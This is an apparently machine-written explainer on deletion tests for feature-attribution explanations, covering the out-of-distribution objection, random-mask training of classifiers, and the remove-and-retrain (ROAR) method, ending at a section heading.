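# Training classifiers on randomly masked inputs to make deletion tests valid

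## What is a deletion test, and why are deleted inputs a problem?

A deletion test checks an explanation of a machine-learning classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes (positive or negative, husky or wolf). Many explanations list the most important parts of the input. A deletion test removes those parts, runs the classifier again and records how much the prediction changes. If the parts mattered, the prediction should change. The test takes little compute and needs no human judges. But it runs the classifier on inputs with pieces missing, and ordinary training contains no such inputs. One remedy, which several research groups proposed around 2020 and 2021, is to include inputs with randomly chosen pieces missing in the training data.

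### Attribution and removal

An attribution assigns a score to each feature of an input, such as a word, a pixel or an image patch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. There are dozens of attribution methods. Some compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. LIME, another popular method, runs the classifier on many perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results.

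The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation). There is no answer key to settle these disagreements because, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a ground truth for explanations would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which researchers lack. They have devised many indirect checks instead (the same review sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups), and deletion tests are among the most common.

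Most classifiers need something in every input position, so deleting a feature usually means putting something else in its place. The rule for what goes there is called the removal operator. For text, the tester can replace the word with a special MASK token, set the numbers that represent the word to zero, cut the word out so that the text closes up, or block the classifier's attention links to it. For images, common replacements are black, the average colour, or noise.

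### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers. Let $f(x)_{\hat y}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class $\hat y$ on the full input $x$, and let $e$ be the set of top-ranked features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \text{ without } e)_{\hat y}$$

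$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(e \text{ alone})_{\hat y}$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability after deleting the top-ranked features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other features, so lower is better.

A classifier might rate an invented review, "A slow but moving film", positive with probability 0.92, and an attribution might rank "moving" as the most important word. Replacing "moving" with MASK lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. Keeping "moving" and masking every other word gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. Both scores are good, because higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. An attribution that ranked "film" first might have a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.37, and the test would rank it lower.

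Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the supposed reasons for its prediction, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. An attribution ranks features rather than selecting a fixed set, so the tester must also decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. On their film-review data, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

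Such tests are still common. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, masks the highest-ranked words and measures the change in the predicted probability of dementia, then restores the words to check whether the prediction recovers.

### The out-of-distribution objection

The probability may have fallen from 0.92 to 0.40 because the model relied on "moving" as evidence. It may also have fallen because "A slow but MASK film" is unlike any review in the training data, in which case masking any other word might have lowered it too. Inputs that differ from the training data in this way are called out-of-distribution, and training did not determine how the model should respond to them.

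*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version of the objection, which is that when performance degrades after deletion, it is unclear whether the cause is the shift in distribution or the loss of informative features. In its supporting experiment, a standard image network correctly labelled 76.68 per cent of the intact test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a constant colour replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to label most of the pictures. Lost information therefore need account for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. Deleting 90 per cent of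 an input is extreme, and masking one word in a review will do less damage, but the experiment shows how large the distortion can get.

The objection has held up. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) still cites Hooker and colleagues for the point that the drop measured in a deletion test reflects both the importance of the deleted input and distribution shift. For images, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on one ImageNet classifier and found that changing only the removal operator (what fills the deleted pixels) changed the methods' rankings.

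Even in a linear model, the best ranking of features depends on how they are deleted. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, while adding noise $\xi$ changes it by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on the feature's value. Picard and colleagues prove that the best ranking under one operator is therefore not the best under the other. Deep networks add a further problem, because the filler that replaces deleted inputs can itself affect the prediction. When Picard and colleagues gave a network images made only of filler, it assigned confident classes to most of them.

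Picard and colleagues argue against using a more natural-looking filler to solve this problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test should remove the snow, but a generative model that fills the hole plausibly will put snow back, so the evidence remains. Among the fixed fillers they tested, those that removed information well also pushed images further from the training distribution.

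Their results show that out-of-distribution images affect the deletion test less than the reverse procedure, which starts from pure filler and adds the top-ranked pixels back. Most of a deletion score on images builds up in the early steps, while the picture is still close to normal, whereas the reverse procedure gets about 80 per cent of its score from out-of-distribution images. By the same reasoning, out-of-distribution inputs should affect sufficiency more than comprehensiveness on text, because sufficiency keeps a few words and masks the rest.

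### "That model, that input, that change"

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that deleted inputs are a problem but reject the usual explanation of why. For a given trained model, they argue, there is no ambiguity about what caused a drop in confidence, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. The prediction might have held if the training data had included masked inputs, but that training would have produced a different classifier, and how it would have behaved is a separate question.

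A second experiment of Hooker and colleagues turns out to illustrate the reply, though they offered it as evidence for their own side. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. Deletion without retraining made this ranking look good, because accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy held until the informative features began to go. Each feature followed the formula

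$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i \eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}$$

where the class depends only on $z$, and $a_i$ is zero for the 12 useless features. All 16 share the noise term $\eta$, which is typically far larger than the signal. A linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. So the useless features say nothing about the class on their own, and a fitted model can depend on them all the same. Whether the deletion test went wrong here depends on whether it was meant to find features that are informative in the data or features that the fitted model uses.

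If the reply is right, the possibility that distribution shift caused the drop is not by itself a reason to distrust the test, so Hase and colleagues look for a stronger reason.

### Social misalignment

They take it from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, who observed that an explanation can be accurate about a model's mechanism and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a two-stage classifier, in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor makes its decision from those words alone. The selected words look like a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is too short, using the word "disappointed". The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews,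 so it classifies the review as negative and passes on "disappointed", which looks like better evidence and will lead the predictor to the same verdict. A reader would take "disappointed" as the basis for the decision, although the selector chose the word after deciding. Jacovi and Goldberg call such explanations misaligned because the way they convey information differs from the way readers try to interpret them.

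Hase and colleagues apply this to attributions in two steps. They first suggest that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a class. They mean the typical person who has heard that attributions find the "important" features, and they acknowledge that different groups will read attributions differently. People would therefore expect the explanation to depend on the data and the training procedure, but not on the random seed or the model prior. The random seed is the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The model prior is roughly the leanings that the designer's choices build into the model before training.

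Masking inputs can make a neural network's outputs depend more on its random seed and training settings. These affect outputs even on familiar inputs, but there the training data pushes different runs towards the same answers. If training never included masked inputs, the data doesn't push the runs to agree on them.

In their example, BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, such as "good" (positive) and "gross" (negative). The deletion test explains a prediction by replacing the word with MASK. Because the word is the entire input, every prediction is compared with the same quantity, the classifier's output for a lone MASK token. BERT saw MASK in pretraining, where it learned to recover masked words, but MASK never had a sentiment label, so the classifier's output for it is an arbitrary result of the seed, the prior and the training settings.

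Invented numbers show how much hangs on this one output. Suppose two training runs agree on every real word and differ only on MASK:

| Word | Probability of predicted class | Comprehensiveness if MASK is 0.50 positive | Comprehensiveness if MASK is 0.90 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (positive) | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| gross (negative) | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

In the run with MASK at 0.90, positive words look almost irrelevant to their own classification and negative words look decisive, even though both classifiers have learned the same things about "good" and "gross". The same problem affects any score that uses masked inputs to compare attribution methods, and Hase and colleagues argue that the metrics are misaligned too.

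Experiments are needed to show how far the example carries over to full sentences. A review with one word masked still contains much that training covered, so the untrained part of the response should matter less. There is ample evidence that seeds matter in general. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), five models of student data that differed only in their training seed gave widely varying importance scores, while changing the explanation method's seed made much less difference. But two seeds can also produce classifiers that really do use different features, and then their attributions ought to differ. Variation between seeds counts as misalignment only where it comes from responses that training did not determine, as all of it does in the single-word case.

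### The proposal

If the problem is that training never determined the model's response to masked inputs, the direct fix is to train on them. Hase, Xie and Bansal note in the slides of their conference talk, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Finding Feature Importance* (2021), that a learned output for MASK would reflect uncertainty about the label. For a dictionary with equal numbers of positive and negative words, that output would be a probability near 0.5, whatever the random seed. The drop from 0.97 for "good" would then measure how much the word changes the prediction compared with having no information.

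The remedy, random-mask training, is to train or fine-tune a classifier on copies of its inputs with randomly chosen features removed. This produces a mask-trained classifier, as opposed to a standard one. Jacovi and Goldberg had already added randomly highlighted inputs when fine-tuning BERT, so that their predictor could handle both full and partial texts. Hase and colleagues then recommended the procedure to anyone who wants to explain a classifier by removing features. They say that what the model learns from data will resolve the misalignment "to a great extent", but they do not guarantee that the procedure eliminates the influence of seed and prior.

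*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the input, and the model must have been trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs that define the attribution. For masking, this requires masked contexts during training, so a mask-based attribution of a standard classifier fails the definition however well it predicts the effects of deletion.

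## How is a classifier trained on randomly masked inputs?

Random-mask training changes the data that a classifier learns from and leaves the rest of the procedure alone. Ordinary training goes through the data in small batches, compares the classifier's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Random-mask training does the same with masked inputs mixed in. For each batch, the steps are:

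1. Take a set of inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$.
2. For some or all of them, draw at random a set $S$ of features to keep. The draw ignores both the label and the content of the input.
3. Apply the removal operator to every feature outside $S$. This should be the operator that the deletion test will use later.
4. Give the masked input the same label as the original.
5. Add the loss on the masked inputs to the loss on the intact ones, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

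The review "A slow but moving film", labelled positive, might therefore also appear in training as "A MASK but MASK film", again labelled positive.

The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training then minimises

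$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log f(x)_y\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[-\log f(x_S)_y\big]$$

where $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ visible, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training data or over the random masks.

### The best output for a masked input

In step 4, the classifier has to learn to label a review positive even if the review has lost the word "moving" and may no longer read as positive. Hase and colleagues defend this step in the supplement to their paper. They argue that an optimal model will base its prediction on the remaining evidence and allow for the possibility that the missing words could have changed the label.

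Cross-entropy produces this behaviour without any special instruction. Suppose that 100 training reviews all turn into "A slow but MASK film" after masking. In 80 of them the hidden word was something like "moving" and the label is positive, and in the other 20 it was something like "pointless" and the label is negative. The classifier cannot tell the 100 copies apart, so it must give all of them the same probability $q$ of being positive. Its average loss is

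$$-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where it equals 0.50. A more confident output of 0.95 costs 0.64, and a non-committal 0.5 costs 0.69. Every copy has a definite label, but the best output is the proportion of positive labels among inputs that look the same.

The general argument is short. Fix the set $S$ and the visible values $x_S$. If the classifier outputs the distribution $q$ over classes, and $p$ is the true distribution of labels among inputs that look like this, the expected loss is

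$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x_S, S)\,\log q_y = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the label is given the visible features, and nothing the classifier does can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the best output is $p(y \mid x_S, S)$. Because the draw of $S$ ignored the input and its label, the positions of the gaps carry no information about the class, and the optimum simplifies to

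$$f^*(x_S)_y = p(y \mid x_S)$$

In words, the ideal mask-trained classifier outputs the probability of each class given the features that are still visible.

The last step requires the mask to be independent of the label. If the trainer masked more words in negative reviews, the number of MASK tokens would be evidence of a negative label, and the classifier would learn to use it, a problem called mask leakage. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) gives the corresponding proof for images, showing that a mask independent of the class has zero mutual information with it and therefore cannot reveal it.

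In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) aim at the same optimum for language models. They call a model compatible when its outputs on partial inputs match these conditional probabilities. They illustrate this with an artificial language where the right answer is easy to calculate. Each string has 17 random binary digits, and the model predicts whether most are ones or zeros. If the only visible digit is a one, the correct probability that most are ones is 0.60. It rises to 0.93 when the only visible digits are five ones, and to 1 when they are nine ones. The predictions of a model trained only on complete strings did not reflect this uncertainty.

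$p(y \mid x_S)$ is also an average over the possible values of the missing features, weighted by how likely each is given the visible ones. A tester can estimate this average without retraining the classifier. One of the removal operators that Hase and colleagues compare uses BERT to propose words for the gaps, runs the classifier on each completed text and combines the predictions. Even with only 10 completions per input, this method was more than ten times slower than the other operators, whereas a mask-trained classifier needs only one run per input.

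### A worked example with two features

Suppose that two classes, positive and negative, are equally common, and that each input has two features. Feature A points to the correct class 90 per cent of the time and feature B 80 per cent of the time. They are conditionally independent, which means that once the class is known, an error in one feature says nothing about whether the other is also wrong. If both point to positive, Bayes' rule gives

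$$p(\text{positive} \mid A, B) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.74} = 0.973$$

The ideal mask-trained classifier gives these outputs:

| Visible features | Probability of positive | Fall from 0.973 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.973 | – |
| A only (B deleted) | 0.9 | 0.073 |
| B only (A deleted) | 0.8 | 0.173 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.473 |

Deleting A lowers the output by 0.173 and deleting B lowers it by 0.073, so the deletion test ranks A, the more reliable feature, higher. A standard classifier trained on the same data learns only the 0.973 output for inputs with both features present. Training doesn't determine its outputs when one or both features are missing, so the deletion test could rank A and B in either order.

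The drops from deleting A and B separately add up to 0.246, about half the drop from deleting both. This happens because the features are redundant, so when one is deleted, the other still supports the same class. A small drop after a single deletion therefore does not mean that a feature is uninformative, even when the classifier is ideal.

If the two features disagree, with A pointing to positive and B to negative, the probability of positive is 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. Deleting B raises it to 0.9, which gives a comprehensiveness of −0.208. The negative value is correct here because B was evidence against the predicted class, although DeYoung and colleagues called negative comprehensiveness counter-intuitive.

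Real classifiers only approximate this ideal, which depends on having plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent all the conditional probabilities, and masks that cover the subsets the test will use. In practice, a particular copy of a 100-word review with half its words hidden will appear once, with one label. The network then averages over labels only if it makes similar predictions for similar inputs, and a large network could memorise individual copies instead.

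The removal operator also matters, because the classifier can allow for missing features only if it can tell that they are missing. A black patch in a photograph might be a deleted region or a dark doorway. Cutting words out of a text hides how many are gone and where they were. Blocking attention to the removed words avoids this problem because the remaining words keep their original positions. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different words using a set of weights. Hase and colleagues set the weights of removed words to zero and rescale the others to sum to 1.

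### Asking for an uncertain answer

An alternative to keeping the label is to tell the classifier to be uncertain when the important parts of an input have gone. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, do this for models that answer questions about images. Their aim is to make the models more accurate by using human annotations of which image regions matter. They create two kinds of masked copy. When only the important regions remain, the model should still give the correct answer. When only the unimportant regions remain, the loss pushes the model towards a uniform distribution, in which every possible answer has the same probability:

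$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform} \,\|\, f(x_{\text{unimportant}})\big)$$

They also train a comparison model on random subsets of regions with the original label, which is ordinary random-mask training.

A uniform target differs from $p(y \mid x_S)$ in most cases. Even when the remaining regions are useless, the best prediction is the frequency of each answer in the data, and some answers are far more common than others. The question is also still visible, so a model asked what colour the grass is could reasonably predict green without seeing the picture.

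The larger problem for a deletion test is that someone must decide in advance which parts of the input are important. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an annotator would probably mark only the dog. A picture of snow alone would then get a uniform target, even though snow predicts huskies in that data. This may well produce a better classifier, but it also trains the classifier to lower its probability whenever the marked regions are removed. An attribution that agrees with the annotators will therefore score well on comprehensiveness partly because of how the classifier was trained.

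Ying and colleagues contrast their target with earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to predict any class except the true one when the important foreground was removed. With only two classes, this means training the classifier to predict the opposite class. In the two-feature example, removing everything important would move the output towards 0 instead of 0.5, so the absence of evidence for a class would count as evidence against it.

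Keeping the original label avoids these choices. The classifier's output stays confident if the visible features are informative about the class, but if they reveal little, training on copies with different labels pulls the output towards the class frequencies. The classifier therefore learns from the data when to be uncertain, so nobody has to mark which masked inputs are uninformative.

### How much to remove, and how often

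The published recipes differ mainly in how many features they remove. Hase and colleagues call theirs Counterfactual Training, because a masked input is a counterfactual version of the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) call theirs masked fine-tuning in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. The table compares them with the schemes for images and for next-word prediction.

| Recipe | Intact inputs | Amount removed from the others | Removal operator |
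|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, text | half, after doubling the batch | 50, 80, 90 or 95% of words | blocked attention, MASK token, zero vector or cutting out |
| Madsen and colleagues, text | half of each batch | a rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 100% | MASK token |
| Hesse and colleagues, images | half | one of 16 patches | zero |
| Vafa and colleagues, next word | half, on average | a number drawn so that every context size is equally likely | blocked attention |

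All four leave half of the inputs intact. In theory the share should make no difference, because a classifier that can recognise masked inputs can learn the best output for masked and intact inputs separately. In a real network, both kinds of input share the same weights, so learning to handle one can worsen performance on the other. Madsen and colleagues compare their procedure to learning two tasks at once, ordinary classification and coping with masks. When they masked every training input, accuracy on intact text fell and training often became unstable.

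There are two ways to mask half of the training inputs. Hase and colleagues keep every input in the batch and add a masked copy of each, which doubles the inputs in each pass through the data. In their experiments on the effect of masking, they compensated by training for 10 passes instead of the 20 they used for standard classifiers. Madsen and colleagues keep the batch at its normal size and mask half of it. Each input is then intact only about half the time, and their models needed somewhat more passes, up to roughly twice as many. The two methods therefore require similar amounts of computation.

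Hase and colleagues chose their masking levels to match the sufficiency test, which keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. The levels match the comprehensiveness test less well, because it removes 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and only 50 per cent removal appears in training. When a review is missing a tenth of its words, the classifier has to interpolate between the intact and half-masked inputs it was trained on. For tasks that combine a document with a question, Hase and colleagues never remove words from the question when testing explanations, because the question determines what the model should look for.

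The uniform rate in masked fine-tuning closes this gap. Madsen and colleagues needed it because their deletion test removes words in stages until none are left. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that also learned to fill in masked words during pretraining. They argue that pretraining alone is not enough, because it usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of the words, and later training on intact text is likely to make the model forget what it learned about the MASK token.

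Madsen and colleagues also change how the final version of the model is chosen. Developers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. If that set contains only intact inputs, the choice doesn't reflect how well each version handles masked ones. They therefore add a randomly masked copy of the validation set, so that performance on both intact and masked inputs affects the choice.

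Drawing a rate first and then choosing the words gives the classifier both short and long subsets to train on. Tossing a coin for every word would make every subset equally likely, but almost all subsets of a long text contain about half of its words. Vafa and colleagues work this out for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. With coin tosses, 99 per cent of the masked contexts would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the probability of a context with fewer than 10 would be below $10^{-284}$. The model would in effect never be trained on the short contexts that explanations consist of. So they use the full context half of the time, and otherwise draw a size uniformly between 1 and the full length and pick a random subset of that size. Coin tosses were good enough for their artificial language, because its strings are so short that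 every size turns up anyway.

### Matching the test exactly

With images, training can match testing more closely if the test is simple. Hesse and colleagues divide each picture into 16 patches and delete one patch at a time. They then check whether the patches with the highest attributions are the ones whose deletion most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. This test uses only 17 versions of each picture, the intact one and the 16 with a single patch missing.

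To score one picture, the tester compares the intact version with each of 16 damaged versions, each missing a different patch. Across these comparisons, the intact version appears 16 times and each damaged version once. Training keeps this 16-to-1 ratio by leaving a picture intact with probability 1/2 and otherwise removing one patch at random, which gives each damaged version a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. Hesse and colleagues conclude that training and test inputs have exactly the same distribution, on the usual assumption that the original training and test photographs do too.

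The ratio depends partly on how runs of the intact picture are counted. The tester only has to run it once, and counting it once would give a ratio of 1:1:…:1. It matters more that training includes every version the test can produce, which is feasible with 17 versions but infeasible with the $2^{100}$ possible subsets of a 100-word review.

The exact match holds only when one patch is missing. A standard deletion test that removes the top 20 per cent of a picture would take out about three of the 16 patches, and such pictures would still be out-of-distribution. Deleting patches one by one will also miss some redundancy, as the two-feature example showed. Because patches are coarse, the test cannot show which pixels inside a patch mattered.

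Hesse and colleagues take networks that others have already trained and fine-tune them for 30 passes through ImageNet. This takes about seven hours for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They fine-tune again for each other filler they try, such as random values or a blurred version of the picture, because a classifier that has learned to treat zero patches as missing has not learned to do the same with blurred ones.

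### Models that predict the next word

Most current language models are decoder-only models, which generate text by predicting each word from the words before it. Such a model is also a classifier, with one class for each word in its vocabulary. But it was pretrained without a MASK token and only on contexts without gaps. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicts poorly from isolated words. For example, if the only visible word is "the" and it isn't the first word of the text, the model's top prediction for the next word is "the" again.

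Their explanations depend on such predictions because they search for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model still predicts the same next word, starting with almost nothing and adding one word at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with the sampling scheme described above, blocking attention to the hidden words. This took 15 hours on a single graphics processor. They used much heavier masking for a translation model, because a translated word usually depends on very few others. Half of the time they kept every word. Otherwise they dropped each word of a $T$-word sentence with probability $1 - 1/T$, which leaves one word on average.

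Madsen and colleagues restrict their recipe to models that already support a MASK token, and expect decoder-only models to be harder to adapt. They suggest inserting mask tokens into the input during an extra round of pretraining, while the model continues to predict the next word, or converting the decoder into a BERT-type model. They also suggest that it might be enough to tell a chatbot in the prompt that parts of the text have been redacted. Prompting would not train the model on masked inputs, however.

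Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, show that the need for random-mask training may depend on how the decoder became a classifier. They compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google: one fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and a general instruction-following version used without further fine-tuning. Neither had random-mask training. They counted a masked review as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99 per cent of the original reviews. When they masked top-ranked words, at least 93 per cent of the reviews were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for the fine-tuned one. This check measures only the likelihood of the text, so the low figure does not establish that the fine-tuned model has learned which label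 a masked review should get.

Their remedy uses random masks to train a separate editor and leaves the classifier unchanged, because they argue that fine-tuning a classifier on partly erased inputs can require a lot of computation and is not always practical. The editor is trained to restore texts with 5 to 50 per cent of the words masked, given the correct label. In the test, it receives a text with the top-ranked words masked and the label of a competing class, and fills the gaps with words that suit that class. The better the attribution, the fewer words the editor should need to change before the classifier switches its prediction. Because the editor aims at another class, it is less likely to restore the deleted evidence than a generative model that simply fills the hole behind a husky.

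*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also adjusts the test, for decoder-only models. Attribution methods spread their scores very differently, so a test that perturbs words according to their scores leaves more of the text intact for some methods than for others. The paper rescales the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount of information. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model still has to respond to perturbed inputs that training may not have prepared it for.

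*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* keeps the requirement on training in its definition of a faithful attribution and extends it from deleted words to interventions on concepts. In these interventions, the tester changes a value inside the model that represents a concept and leaves the text unchanged. The changed value must stay within the range observed for that concept or come from values sampled for it.

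## Why mask at random and not where an explanation points?

Later researchers mask at random mainly because of defects in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method proposed by Hooker and colleagues. ROAR trains the classifier on the inputs that the deletion test produces, with the top-ranked features removed. This might seem more efficient than random masking, which trains the classifier on many inputs that no deletion test will produce.

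### Remove and retrain

To score one attribution method with ROAR, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Train a classifier normally and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
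4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the removed pixels contained information. The new classifier was trained only on altered images, so the altered test images are not out-of-distribution for it. Hooker and colleagues added a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges, as controls that don't depend on the classifier. A useful attribution method should beat both.

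They ran the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Three of the methods were basic: the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backprop, which blocks negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. The others combined 15 estimates from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

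| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

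The basic methods did worse than a random guess, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Hooker and colleagues say this was true of the basic methods at every level of removal, but in their figures Guided Backprop narrowly beat random on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed (on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 72.29, against 72.65 for random). Without retraining, the basic methods had all seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever pixels were removed.

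The results for plain SmoothGrad are stranger. On Birdsnap, after removal of the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients ranked highest, retrained networks still reached 64.54 per cent, only two points less than with whole pictures. With a random tenth of the pixels, they reached only 38.12 per cent. The tenth ranked least important therefore seems to have held nearly all the information the networks needed. Part of the reason may be that a ranking from high to low puts strongly negative pixels last, and these may also be informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic methods' scores, so that only their size counted, those methods went from worse than a random ranking to slightly better. The retrained networks also had information from the shape of the removed area.

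### A new classifier for every score

ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in total, including those for a reverse version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 training runs. That was feasible on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but not on ImageNet.

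The comparison may also be unfair. Hesse and colleagues object that ROAR trains separate classifiers for each attribution method, and that none of these is the classifier whose predictions the method explained. ROAR also cannot check the explanation of a single prediction, because it returns an average accuracy over a whole test set.

### Redundant features

If accuracy stays high after removal, the attribution may have been bad, or the removed features may have had duplicates elsewhere in the input. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They expected that testing at several levels of removal would reveal duplicates, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last one was removed.

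In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, which preceded the work on masked fine-tuning, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) try to remove an ambiguity in ROAR scores. Suppose a short review calls a film great and adds that the writer liked it. If a classifier relies on "great" alone, a faithful attribution will rank "great" first and "liked" low. But when ROAR masks "great" and retrains, the new classifier learns to use "liked" and accuracy doesn't drop, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score.

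Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10 per cent of words, retrains the classifier, recomputes the attribution for the new classifier, and masks the next 10 per cent according to the new ranking. The earlier masks stay in place. Once the classifier has switched to relying on "liked", a faithful attribution will rank "liked" first, and the next round will mask it. Hooker and colleagues had recommended recomputing for models that ignore some of their inputs, but their experiments were too large to do it.

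Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on the artificial data with 16 features from the ROAR paper, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution. It gave the same curve as the correct order, which removes the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse curve. With real text the correction is only approximate, because words that duplicate one another can be removed in the same 10 per cent step or remain after it. Removing one word at a time would be safer but would need a new training run for every word.

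They then tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets, with RoBERTa and with an older type of network, a BiLSTM with attention. They scored each method by the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the attribution, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of zero means the method did no better than random masking. No method did best in every test. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 35.1 on film reviews and the plain gradient scored 25.4, but on one artificial question-answering task Integrated Gradients scored −27.9 and the plain gradient 34.0. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with the BiLSTM. These results contradict the consistent ranking that Hooker and colleagues found for images, where the same two methods did best on every dataset.

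Random masking solves a problem that Recursive ROAR shares with ROAR, but it does not solve redundancy. An ideal classifier trained on randomly masked inputs will also keep predicting positive from "liked" when "great" is masked, as in the two-feature example.

### Information in the shape of the mask

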